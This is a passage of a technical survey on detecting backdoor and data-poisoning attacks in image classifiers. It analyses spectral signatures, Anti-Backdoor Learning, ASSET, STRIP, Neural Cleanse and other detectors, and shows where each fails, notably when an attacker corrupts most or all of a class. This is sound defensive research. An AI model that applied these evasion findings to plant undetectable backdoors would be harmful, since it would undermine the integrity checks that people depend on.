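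If k-means did separate the groups at 50%, retraining might have caught the attack, though Tamang did not run this test. A network trained on clean data gave the target label to 3.9% of marked test images. At that rate, it would give the target label to about 195 of the 5,000 poisoned images. The other 4,805 would be divided among nine labels, so the most common of these would have at least 534. Chen and colleagues' ratio of the first count to the second would then be at most 0.37, below their cut-off of 1.

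Tamang does not explain why the spectral method fails. The guard cannot be the cause, because the spectral method doesn't use one. The two-group calculation gives a possible explanation. When exactly half of the class is corrupted, the class mean lies midway between the two groups, so their scores are equal.

The comparison is complicated because Tamang replaces each spectral score with its rank within the class, from 0 to 1, before comparing images across the whole dataset. Every clean class therefore has images with ranks near 1. When half of a class is poisoned, even a perfect detector can at best put the poisoned images in the top half of that class, with an average rank of 0.75. A random clean image from another class would outrank a random poisoned one a quarter of the time, so the highest possible AUROC on CIFAR-10 is about 0.78.

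The PneumoniaMNIST results support this reading. With ranks of this kind, a perfect detector would have AUROCs of 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poisoning rates, and Tamang measured 0.986, 0.940 and 0.894. The spectral scores must therefore have separated the poisoned X-rays from the clean ones in their class almost perfectly, and the apparent decline in AUROC comes from the ranking.

We can remove this effect from the CIFAR-10 results by inferring the AUROC within the target class, which is about 0.97 when the corrupted share is 9.1%, 0.94 at 33.3% and 0.58 at 50%. The detector therefore still worked well at one third but was close to guessing at one half. In the two-group model, a gap of seven standard deviations gives 0.95 at one third and exactly 0.5 at one half. Real groups are not perfect bell curves, and lopsided ones could explain the remaining difference.

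This fit doesn't prove the explanation. The network trains on different data at each poisoning rate, so the gap and the spread may change too, and Tamang reports neither. The experiment also stops at a corrupted share of 50%, before the predicted reversal. A poisoning rate of 15% would raise the share to 60%, and the AUROC within the target class should then fall well below 0.5.

### Results above one half

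Yang and colleagues report results beyond that point, although they used SPECTRE instead of the original spectral method. If most of the class is poisoned, SPECTRE's robust estimates of the mean and covariance may describe the poisoned examples, so the clean ones would look like outliers.

Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. Their figures imply that it generally flagged that many images within the class. Picking the same number at random would catch a fraction of the poisoned images equal to their share of the class, or about 50% when half the class is poisoned. At that share, SPECTRE caught only 37.5% in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and 40.4% in another on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 images. At a share of 10% on CIFAR-10, it caught at least 97%.

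In relabelling attacks on CIFAR-100 with a corrupted share of 50%, the detector caught 20.2% of the poisoned images in one attack and 93.0% in another. A robust estimate may settle on either the clean or the poisoned group when neither has a majority, which could explain the difference.

The next table covers relabelling attacks with higher corrupted shares. The last column is calculated from the number of images SPECTRE flagged and the number of poisoned images it caught. If SPECTRE flagged images at random, both percentages would equal the corrupted share.

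| Dataset and attack | Class contamination share | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images in the class flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 66.7% | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BPP | 66.7% | 82.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 83.3% | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-100, FTrojan | 83.3% | 81.7% | 91.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, FTrojan | 90.9% | 90.7% | 93.0% |

In the first row, SPECTRE got the class almost completely backwards, flagging about 492 of the 500 clean images. It still did better than random picks against the BPP attack, which makes small changes to an image's colours, so the gap between the means is not the only thing that matters. In the last three rows, SPECTRE did slightly worse than random picks, yet Yang and colleagues count any detection rate of at least 80% as a success. When 83.3% of the class is poisoned, a detector that flags 2,500 of the 3,000 images catches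 at least 80% of the poisoned ones, even if it ranks every clean image first.

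## Detectors that use learning speed, influence or retraining

Some detectors measure how much an example changes the trained model, or how quickly the model learns it, instead of analyzing the finished representations. Most compare each example with the whole dataset or a trusted set, not with the rest of its class. A corrupt majority within one class therefore doesn't automatically reverse their scores the way it does for spectral signatures.

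### Removing examples and retraining

In reject-on-negative-impact testing, the defender trains one model with a candidate example and one without it, then compares their accuracy on trusted data. If the example lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, the defender rejects it. Researchers developed the test for spam filters, where a single email full of ordinary words can measurably harm a filter trained on a small set.

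The test assumes that each corrupted example does visible damage by itself. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the test may miss a marked example. Also, if 5,000 birds carry a mark and the defender removes one, the network still learns the backdoor from the other 4,999. Even removing a large group may not be enough. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers retrained a network without a random half of the examples behind a simple patch backdoor. The backdoor survived until they removed all of the manipulated examples.

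A defender could apply the test to whole classes instead. Adding 5,000 clean bird photographs should raise a network's accuracy on trusted birds from zero to about 90%. Adding photographs that all carry a mark the network relies on should raise it very little. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, measured this loss of accuracy, though not as a way to detect poisoning. They added faint noise to every training image of one CIFAR-10 class. The network then correctly classified only 2.4% or 2.7% of clean test images from that class, depending on the type of noise, but about 94.6% of those from the other nine. With three or five altered classes, accuracy on those classes was between 0.6% and 3.1%.

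This class-level test needs trusted examples of every class. It would also miss a mark that is sufficient but not necessary for the label.

### Tracing a wrong prediction to its causes

Retraining a neural network once per example is too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without retraining. Up to a choice of sign, the score is

influence = g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

where g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss on a test input and on a training example. A gradient records how the loss responds to small changes in each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its inverse converts the pull of one training example into an estimated shift in the trained parameters. With this sign, a positive score means that the training example supports the model's prediction on the test input.

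On their own, these scores find only a few of the poisoned examples in deep networks, so Li and colleagues measure how the scores change when the defender alters the test input. The defender starts with one input affected by the attack, such as a marked stop sign that the model calls a speed-limit sign, and calculates the influence of every training example on that prediction. The defender then gives the input a random label and blurs, recolours or rotates it, then calculates the scores again. After several alterations, the defender flags the training examples whose scores fell sharply almost every time and retrains the model without them.

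In one attack on CIFAR-100 that poisoned 125 of 50,000 images, the scores of the poisoned images fell consistently, while the scores of the clean images showed no clear trend. The experiments poisoned between 0.25% and 1% of the data. The largest attack on CIFAR-100 moved 350 patched images into a class of 500, so about 41% of the resulting class was poisoned.

The method needs no trusted training examples, but the defender must already have observed an error that the attack caused. It also assumes that the alterations break the link between that error and the poisoned examples without changing the influence of clean ones.

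None of these experiments altered a whole class, but a backdoor planted that way should leave a similar trace, because the method compares two scores for the same training example. If a marked truck is classified as a bird because of the mark, the scores of all 5,000 marked birds should fall. An attack that only makes birds unrecognisable would be harder to trace. The affected input might then be a clean bird that the network classifies as a cat. The training images supporting that classification are probably unaltered photographs of cats, and the method could flag those instead of the altered birds.

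### Examples that a network learns first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 at a rate of 10% with nine backdoor attacks and tracked the training loss. In every attack, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. In six of the nine, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this, because a mark that is difficult to learn gives a weaker backdoor or requires more poisoned examples.

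Their defence uses the difference in two stages. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it replaces the ordinary loss ℓ on each example with

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

When an example's loss ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. When ℓ is below 0.5, the sign changes and training raises it. This keeps the loss of most clean examples near 0.5, while the loss of marked examples tends to drop below 0.5 because the network learns them quickly. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, training lowers the loss on all other examples and raises it on those set aside, so that the network unlearns the link between the mark and the label.

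The defender needs no clean data. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from 83.6% to 84.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested the defence with much more poison. When they poisoned half of CIFAR-10, at least 83% of the target class was corrupt, yet the defence cut the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. When they poisoned 70%, at least 87% of the class was corrupt. The defence still held a simple patch attack to 5%, but two other attacks succeeded 62% and 69% of the time. Learning speed can still reveal poison in a class this corrupt because the defence ranks losses across the entire dataset.

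Two of the nine attacks in the loss experiment were clean-label attacks. If their 10% rate was a share of the dataset, the researchers would have altered every image of one class, but the results suggest they did not. Undefended networks had accuracies of 84.2% and 83.4% under these two attacks, close to the average for all ten attacks. Losing a whole class would have lowered accuracy by roughly another nine points.

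### Backdoors that are slow to learn

Some backdoors are not easy to learn. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anti-Backdoor Learning, used as a detector, found none of the 25 images altered by Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Narcissus uses a mark optimised to resemble the target class's strongest features, and the loss on the marked images does not fall unusually early.

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a more general exception. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker gives each marked image the label of the next class, so a marked airplane is labelled "automobile" and a marked automobile is labelled "bird". The mark alone does not determine the label, so the network also has to recognise the object. During the first ten passes, the attack success rate stayed below the accuracy on ordinary images. When the attacker gave the marked images random labels, the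 success rate stayed near zero.

Hou and colleagues' detector, FLARE, uses activations from all hidden layers rather than learning speed. It puts the activations on a common scale and collects unusually large or small values from each layer. It then drops features from the last few layers until the clean classes lie close together, and divides the whole dataset into two clusters. The defender treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. A cluster is more stable if the density threshold can rise further before the cluster breaks up. This assumes that images with the same mark form a tighter group than clean images from many classes.

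FLARE needs no clean data, and Hou and colleagues report that it works against 22 attacks. It could still have trouble with a whole-class attack because one of its steps removes class-specific features. If every bird image has the mark and no other image does, the mark is a class-specific feature, and FLARE might discard it. This is an inference from the method, not a tested result.

Another detector, Telltale, follows the loss for much longer. Gao, Peng and colleagues presented it in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* at the NDSS security conference in 2025. It records the loss on every example throughout training, but uses only the part of the record after the model has converged, when the relative differences between clean and poisoned examples are larger. It converts this part into frequencies, which distinguish examples whose losses have similar averages but fluctuate differently.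 The density-based algorithm DBSCAN then groups the converted records, and the defender treats the outliers as poisoned.

Telltale found at least 95.52% of the poisoned examples in every test, including those from Narcissus, and flagged at most 0.61% of the clean ones. It needs no trusted set, but it assumes that clean examples form one main group. In CIFAR-10, an altered class would make up only 10% of the dataset, so it could still lie outside that group. However, 5,000 examples with similar records would form a dense second cluster rather than scattered outliers, and the defender would have to treat that cluster as suspicious.

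### Making a network fail on clean data

A defender can use trusted images to create a difference between poisoned and clean images, rather than wait for one to appear. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) do this with Confusion Training, described in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data as usual, then continues training it on suspect images mixed with trusted images that carry random wrong labels. These labels change at every step so that the network can't memorise them, and the mislabelled images count 19 times as much as the suspect data.

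The wrong labels destroy what the network has learned about what frogs and trucks look like, but leave the backdoor largely intact because none of the trusted images has the mark. By the end, the network gets most clean images wrong but still gives the marked images their supplied label, so the defender flags the examples where the network's prediction still matches the supplied label. The full method repeats this six times, each time on a smaller part of the data with a higher proportion of poison.

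With 2,000 trusted images, Confusion Training found more than 90% of the poisoned examples in every main test on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. With only 250 trusted images, it flagged up to 21.4% of the clean examples. The trusted images don't need labels, because the network trained on the suspect data can label them. The method assumes that a network can still fit the backdoor after losing the natural features. This held fairly well even for an all-to-all attack, where the method found 86.6% of the poisoned examples.

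Qi and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, but for clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 they stopped at 5%, which is half of the target class. They did this "to avoid the trivial case that the entire target class is poisoned", since such an attack may badly damage accuracy on clean images. But the last step of their detector makes this case nontrivial.

In that step, the detector decides which classes to check. It divides each class into examples that still fit and examples that don't, and compares two descriptions of their representations. One uses a separate bell curve for each group and the other a single bell curve for the whole class. The detector calculates

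L = the geometric mean of (density under the example's own group ÷ density under the whole class)

and ignores the flagged examples unless L is above 2. If every bird carries the mark, every bird should still fit, so one group is empty. The two descriptions are then identical, L is 1, and the detector ignores the class. A defender could instead count how many examples of each class still fit. In theory, the count would be close to 100% for the marked birds and only a few percent for clean classes.

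ASSET, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses 1,000 trusted, unlabeled images and alternates between two training steps. One step makes the network's scores for the different classes as equal as possible on the trusted images, and the other increases the loss on the suspect data. The steps roughly cancel out for clean images in the suspect data because those images resemble the trusted ones. The poisoned images have no trusted counterpart, so their loss stays high.

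This works less well when poison is rare or slow to learn. ASSET therefore includes an inner loop, in which a small network learns to tell suspect images from trusted ones using the outputs of a model trained on the suspect data. The main network then increases the loss only on the images that the small network most confidently labels as suspect.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET found an average of 95.8% of the poisoned images and flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. It found 92% of the poisoned images in the Narcissus attack, while none of the seven other detectors found more than 12%. The next table shows how many poisoned images each method missed in an attack that blended a faint picture into images and relabelled them. The second column assumes that all the poisoned images came from outside the target class.

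| Poisoned images | Class contamination share | Missed by Anti-Backdoor Learning | Missed by Confusion Training | Missed by ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5% | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| 500 | 9.1% | 41 | 16 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 33.3% | 1,023 | 33 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 4,965 | 3,659 | 13 |
| 25,000 | 83.3% | 13,959 | 25,000 | 8 |

Pan and colleagues suggest that Confusion Training failed at high poisoning rates because its settings suit low ones. The comparison puts Anti-Backdoor Learning at a disadvantage, because that method can remove a backdoor without finding every poisoned image. ASSET found almost all the poisoned data even when five-sixths of the target class was poisoned. It assumes that the attacker poisoned at most half of the whole dataset, but it assumes no such limit for a single class.

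A theoretical argument in the same paper also does not depend on the class contamination share. If clean and poisoned examples are equally common and come from known distributions, the lowest possible error rate for a detector is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If a marked image could never occur naturally, TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists. The defender still has to find it, and 1,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images would include only about 100 birds. But the trusted birds would remain unmarked however many of the suspect birds were marked, so ASSET is a good candidate for detecting a whole-class attack. Pan and colleagues did not test one. ASSET would probably miss a swap of two labels, because the swapped photographs look just like the unlabelled trusted ones.

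Gao and colleagues report that ASSET also fails against backdoors that work only on images from one class, and that it flags far too many examples when the dataset is clean.

### A very simple model as a test

The closest evidence on fully poisoned classes comes from research on unlearnable noise. These experiments usually alter every training image, so no class has any clean examples.

Yu and colleagues separated the noise in several such attacks from the photographs and gave each piece of noise its photograph's label. They then trained a linear model to classify the noise. This kind of model multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. It fitted 91.5% of the noise from one attack and 100% from the others, but only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The noise was much easier to classify than the photographs, even though some attacks had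 used a different pattern for every image.

To test whether this simplicity was enough to explain the damage, Yu and colleagues generated noise without using the photographs or a neural network. They gave each class its own corner of a many-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner and turned each point into a faint pattern of coloured patches. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10. The noise reduced a network's accuracy on clean test images from 94.7% to 13.5%, about as much as noise that took an hour to compute.

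A defender sees the noise and photographs mixed together, so Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) tested the complete images in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. Their defender trains a linear model or a small two-layer network on the suspect dataset, and concludes that the dataset is poisoned if the model fits more than about 70% of the training data. Linear models fit only 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10, 31.7% of CIFAR-100 and 49.4% of Tiny ImageNet. A three-layer network would be too powerful for this test because it also fits clean images well.

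To see why such a simple model can succeed, suppose the attacker gives each class c a random pattern v_c, in which every pixel value is either +ε or −ε. An image x with label y becomes x + v_y. A linear model can use the patterns themselves as weights, so its score for class c is

v_c · x + v_c · v_y

For the correct class, the second term is dε², where d is the number of values in the image. For any other class, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so with the usual noise limit of 8/255, dε² is about 3.0. Much of the first term, which comes from the photograph, also cancels because the signs are random. This model classified 49,963 of the 50,000 altered training images correctly.

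Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for N images and C classes, a linear model can fit the whole altered dataset with a probability of at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

For CIFAR-10 this is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same noise and the same number of images and classes, each image would need about 250,000 values, or roughly 290 × 290 pixels in colour, for the guarantee to apply. The evidence for small images therefore comes from the experiment.

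They propose a second test that damages the photographs but not the noise. The defender adds a large constant, half of the full brightness range, to every pixel in one part of the dataset, trains a network on that part and measures its accuracy on the rest. A network that relies on natural features should do badly. With five types of noise, networks trained on altered data still classified at least 90.8% of altered validation images correctly after a shift of this size, although they scored only 10% to 15% on clean images.

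Both tests assume that the noise is much easier to learn than the photographs. Ordinary random crops and flips during training can stop a linear model from fitting the noise, so the defender may need the two-layer network. With stronger random changes, even the two-layer network fitted only 35.2% of a dataset with one type of class-wise noise, compared with 27.4% of clean CIFAR-10. A defender should therefore run the test on unchanged images.

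### One altered class among clean ones

Zhu and colleagues designed their tests for datasets in which every image is altered, and each test classifies the dataset as a whole. Suppose an attacker alters only one class of CIFAR-10, and a linear model fits every image in that class but still fits only 46.5% of the images in the other nine. The share it fits overall rises to 51.9%, below the 70% cut-off. The attacker would have to alter five of the ten classes to exceed that. In CIFAR-100, altering one class would raise the share from 31.7% to about 32.4%.

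The defender could instead calculate the figure for each class. If the altered birds scored close to 100% while clean classes averaged about 46%, the birds would stand out as a class, even though no bird stood out from the other birds. The defender could also compare each class's average loss early in training. Any comparison between classes requires most classes to be clean. None of the experiments on unlearnable noise described here tested such a per-class detector.

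The same approach might reveal the one-pixel attack. A linear model can subtract one pixel's blue value from the average of its neighbours. In most photographs the difference is small, but it would usually be large when the attacker sets the pixel's blue value to zero. The test would fail on images that are naturally dark at that position.

If a network cannot recognise birds without the mark, the mark was probably easier to learn than beaks and feathers, so there is reason to expect some signal. But the defender compares how fast the network learns the class with how fast it learns other classes. An attacker can make the mark easier to learn relative to the natural features by making the birds harder to recognise, as Turner and colleagues did when they distorted their images. The network might then learn the marked birds no faster than clean trucks. If the mark is sufficient but not necessary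 for recognising a bird, it need not be easier to learn than the natural features, because the network learns both.

Anti-Backdoor Learning could probably isolate some examples of a class whose mark is easy to learn. Its 1% cut would set aside 500 images from CIFAR-10, perhaps all of them marked birds, and leave about 4,500 marked birds in the training set. The second stage would then raise the loss on the 500 and lower it on the 4,500, although both groups have the same mark and label. In an ordinary relabelling attack, the network can learn what the target class looks like from clean examples while it unlearns the mark. A whole-class attack leaves no clean examples of that class, so the defence might further damage the network's ability to recognise it.

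A high score for one class also doesn't prove an attack, since a class whose photographs all came from one camera could be just as easy to fit as a poisoned one. Swapping the labels of two whole classes leaves both exactly as hard to learn as before, so neither learning speed nor a simple model can reveal the swap.

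## Detectors that inspect the trained model or compare classes

Marked birds may look exactly alike and still have an unusual effect on the network trained on them. The detectors in this section look for that effect. They judge an input, a class or a whole network, so they don't use the other examples in a class as a baseline. Most work on a trained network without its training data, which suits someone who has downloaded a model. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training.

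### Blending an input with other images

An effective backdoor trigger overrides everything else in an image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to test inputs that arrive while a network is in use. The defender blends the incoming image with each of, say, 100 clean images and has the network classify the results. Blending an ordinary handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0 usually changes the predicted label. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, the network keeps predicting 7.

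The score is the average uncertainty, or entropy, of the predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to label i for blend n. With ten labels, H lies between 0 and about 3.3. Strictly, it measures how sure the network is about each blend and not whether its answers agree. A network that confidently gave a different digit each time would also score 0. The test works because blends of clean images tend to leave the network unsure.

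To set an alarm threshold, the defender scores clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores, and picks the value that 1% of clean images should fall below. For one CIFAR-10 network, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the threshold at 0.28. All 2,000 triggered images scored below it and were flagged. On MNIST, 1.85% of digits with a square trigger got past a threshold set the same way.

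STRIP doesn't compare labels, so it can handle many backdoors at once. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one network, one for each CIFAR-10 label. With a threshold that flags 0.5% of clean images, the detector missed at most 0.1% of triggered images for any label. It works less well when a trigger affects only some classes. In one experiment, a trigger made the network classify images from seven classes as horses 98.2% of the time but seldom worked on ships or trucks. The researchers concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against this kind of trigger unless the defender already has some triggered images.

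These experiments used relabelling attacks, not whole-class attacks. In principle, the signal should still appear in a whole-class attack if the mark controls the prediction. A defender could also run STRIP on the training set, where all 5,000 marked birds should get low scores. Blending might erase a very weak mark, though. The one-pixel attack sets a single blue value to zero, and adding another photograph usually makes that value positive again.

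The clean images must also come from outside the altered dataset. Suppose a tenth of the images used to set the threshold are marked birds with scores near 0, and the rest score as before. The mean falls from 0.97 to about 0.87, and the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to about 0.41. The 1% threshold is then about −0.07. Entropy is never negative, so the detector would flag nothing.

### The smallest pattern that leads to each label

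Turning every photograph of a truck, ship or cat into a "bird" normally takes a large change. If the network has a backdoor for "bird", adding the trigger is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for such shortcuts. For each label, the defender looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that change an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 replaces the pixel completely, and 0 leaves it alone. The search minimises

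(loss for the chosen label) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

and adjusts λ so that the pattern sends more than 99% of clean images to that label. The sum of the mask values is the size of the pattern, measured in pixels, with a half-transparent pixel counting as half.

The defender repeats the search for every label and then looks for an unusually small pattern. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the calculation for the label with the smallest pattern:

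anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag any label whose index is above 2 and whose pattern is smaller than the median.

They tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. In several cases, the search also recovered a pattern close to the real trigger. For example, when the trigger was a 16-pixel square on traffic signs, it found a 14.71-pixel pattern in the same place. But on a set of 1,283 faces, it flagged 23 clean labels along with the backdoored one.

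### A worked example with ten classes

Suppose an attacker has marked every bird image in CIFAR-10, and the mark alone is enough to make the network classify an image as a bird. The sizes in this table are invented.

| Label | Pattern size in pixels | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 62 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Automobile | 71 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bird | 12 | 52 | 5.4 |
| Cat | 55 | 9 | 0.9 |
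| Deer | 68 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 58 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Frog | 74 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Horse | 66 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ship | 60 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Truck | 77 | 13 | 1.3 |

The median size is 64 and the MAD is 6.5, so the denominator is about 9.6. Bird stands out clearly even though every bird in the training set carries the mark, because the detector compares bird with the other nine labels. A whole-class attack defeats a search for outliers within the class, but it doesn't necessarily defeat this kind of detector.

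The comparison still requires a clean majority, in this case of classes. In the next table, more labels have patterns of 9 to 15 pixels, while the pattern sizes for the clean labels are unchanged.

| Altered labels | Median size | 1.4826 × MAD | Index of altered labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 9.6 | 5.4 | The altered label |
| 4 | 64 | 17.0 | 2.9 to 3.2 | All four altered labels |
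| 5 | 38 | 40.8 | 0.6 to 0.7 | None |
| 7 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 to 1.0 | None |

With seven altered labels, the three clean ones have indexes of about 13 or 14, but the detector ignores them because their patterns are unusually large. If it also flagged large patterns, it would flag only the clean classes. The median breaks down here because most classes are altered, just as it does when most examples are poisoned.

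Real networks reach the limit with fewer backdoored labels. Wang and colleagues could detect up to three backdoored labels out of ten on MNIST, and up to 24 of 65 and 375 of 1,283 on two face datasets. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors.

The search for patterns still worked when the comparison between classes failed. The researchers put a backdoor in every traffic-sign label, recovered patterns for all of them, and added the patterns to clean, correctly labeled images. Retraining on those images cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A defender who knew the normal pattern size from other, trusted networks could also skip the comparison.

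### Large marks and distinctive classes

The method assumes that the trigger is small. On traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, the detector missed opaque squares larger than 14 × 14 because the patterns it found for them were about as large as those for clean labels. A faint mark over the whole image can also count as large. To shift a mid-grey pixel by 8/255, the usual limit for invisible noise, the mask needs a value of about 0.063. Over 1,024 pixels, this adds up to about 64, the same as an opaque 8 × 8 square. The class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues could therefore be harder to find this way than the one-pixel mark, although the search might succeed with only part of the noise.

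The one-pixel mark never fooled a network on more than 99% of marked test images, the success rate that the search requires. The recovered pattern would therefore probably have to be larger than one pixel, though it could still be much smaller than the other recovered patterns.

Some clean classes naturally have small patterns because a few features are enough to identify them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* deals with this by searching for patterns that don't resemble the class's ordinary features. The reasoning is simplest for a linear classifier, which gives an input y the score w · y for a label with weight vector w. The argument assumes that, for a clean class, w is a weighted sum of the training examples. If the search is limited to inputs at right angles to all those examples, a clean class always scores zero. For a backdoored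 class, w also contains a marked example, and any part of it at right angles to the clean examples can still produce a nonzero score, so the backdoored class stands out however distinctive the other classes are.

The same algebra works for a whole-class attack. If every training bird is yᵢ + b, where b is the mark, then w is a weighted sum of the yᵢ plus a multiple of b. With enough trusted birds that lack the mark, the defender can remove the weighted sum and keep what is distinctive about b. But if the trusted birds come from the altered class, they contain b too, so the search also excludes the mark and the score is zero, as it would be for a clean class.

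### Comparing classes by a gap within each class

A comparison between classes helps only if the quantity being compared survives when the whole class is corrupt. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, compare classes by their input gradients, which record how the loss on an image changes with each pixel. The idea is that a backdoored network is especially sensitive to the pixels under the mark, but only when the mark is present. In their model, the gradient for an image in the target class is

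z = θμ + g

where μ is the trace of the mark, g is random noise, and θ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one.

For each class, the defender finds the main direction of the gradients, projects each image's gradient onto it and splits the results into two clusters. The clusters should be similar if the class is clean and distinct if it is partly poisoned. The defender flags the class with the widest gap between clusters if that gap is large enough compared with the average for the other classes.

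Chan and Ong ran 18 experiments on CIFAR-10, nine with a one-pixel mark and nine with a faint picture laid over the whole image. The target class had the widest gap every time. When they relabelled ships as frogs using a faint picture, the gap was 0.103 for frogs and 0.0186 for the class with the next widest gap. In another experiment, the gap was 0.00365 for the target and 0.00360 for automobiles. A defender who didn't know about the attack could hardly have relied on that difference.

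Each attack moved 500 images into a class of 5,000, so only 9.1% of the enlarged class was corrupt. If the whole class were corrupt, θ would be 1 for every image. The gradients would form one group around μ, the two clusters would split that group into similar halves, and the class would look clean. The method compares all ten classes, but it would probably miss a whole-class attack because it measures a contrast within each class.

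The mark would still leave a trace in a wholly poisoned class, because the theorem that identifies μ as the main direction requires only that some of the class is poisoned. A defender could therefore compare how far each class's average gradient lies from zero. They would have to skip the step, suggested by Chan and Ong, of subtracting the class mean first. Subtracting it works when most images are clean, but in a wholly poisoned class it would remove μ.

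### More poison makes a network easier to detect

For the spectral method, adding poison beyond half of a class reverses the scores. Detectors that inspect the trained network seem to do better with more poison. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) trained networks with different numbers of poisoned images and measured how well a detector could tell them from clean networks, using AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a poisoned network a higher score than a clean one.

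Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector improves on Neural Cleanse, which often found patterns unrelated to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, for example, Neural Cleanse found a pattern that resembled an airplane and made the network classify images as airplanes, although the attacker had not planted it. To avoid this, Lukas and Kerschbaum first use trusted images to repair a copy of the network. They then search for a pattern that changes the predictions of the suspect network but not those of the repaired copy, because a backdoor should affect only the suspect network, while an accidental weakness should affect both.

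The table gives their results for attacks with a small patch. The class contamination shares are calculated from the image counts.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Class contamination share | Attack success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, relabelling | 5 | 0.1% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, relabelling | 20 | 0.4% | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 750 | 15% | 60% | 0.81 |
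| ImageNet, relabelling | 100 | about 8% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, relabelling | 4,000 | over 75% | 93% | 0.96 |

Detection improved as the attacks became more effective, then levelled off on CIFAR-10 once the network misclassified nearly every triggered image. An attacker who marks a whole class loses the advantage of a small attack, which is harder to detect, but the mark might be weaker than the patch used in these experiments.

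No study described in this section tested a class with no clean examples, but two came close. Lukas and Kerschbaum marked 500 of the roughly 1,000 images in one ImageNet class and repeated each marked image 50 times during training. The class then had 25,000 marked copies and roughly 500 clean images, so about 98% of its examples were marked. The AUROC was 1.00 when the mark was a faint reflection, 0.63 for a slight warping of the image and 0.55 for an adversarial pattern, which is computed to mislead networks. The warping attack succeeded only 20% of the time, but the adversarial pattern succeeded 46% of the time. The detector probably missed the adversarial pattern because such patterns can fool the repaired copy too. These figures come from only a few networks for each attack, but they suggest that a nearly total attack on a class can still be hard to detect.

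In the other study, Wang and colleagues used poisoning rates of 10% to 20%, with all the marked images in one class. The face dataset had 375,645 photographs of 1,283 people, or about 293 each on average, so even a 10% rate would corrupt about 99% of an average person's class. Neural Cleanse still flagged the right label. This is encouraging, but the few remaining clean images can matter a great deal, as the experiments with unlearnable noise showed. Those images also keep the network accurate on ordinary photographs of the class.

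Both tests also depended on the kind of mark. Abad and colleagues report that researchers rarely test backdoor defences against clean-label attacks, which include most published whole-class attacks. Over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the common version of ImageNet.

### Hiding one class inside another

An attacker can also corrupt a classifier without adding any mark to the examples. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe an attacker who takes examples of something the classifier has no label for and labels them as a known class. For instance, a classifier for nine kinds of object, none of them ships, might learn from photographs of ships labelled "truck". It then treats ships as a kind of truck. The researchers suggest that an attacker could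 use this to get past an access-control system or to have an enemy classified as a friend.

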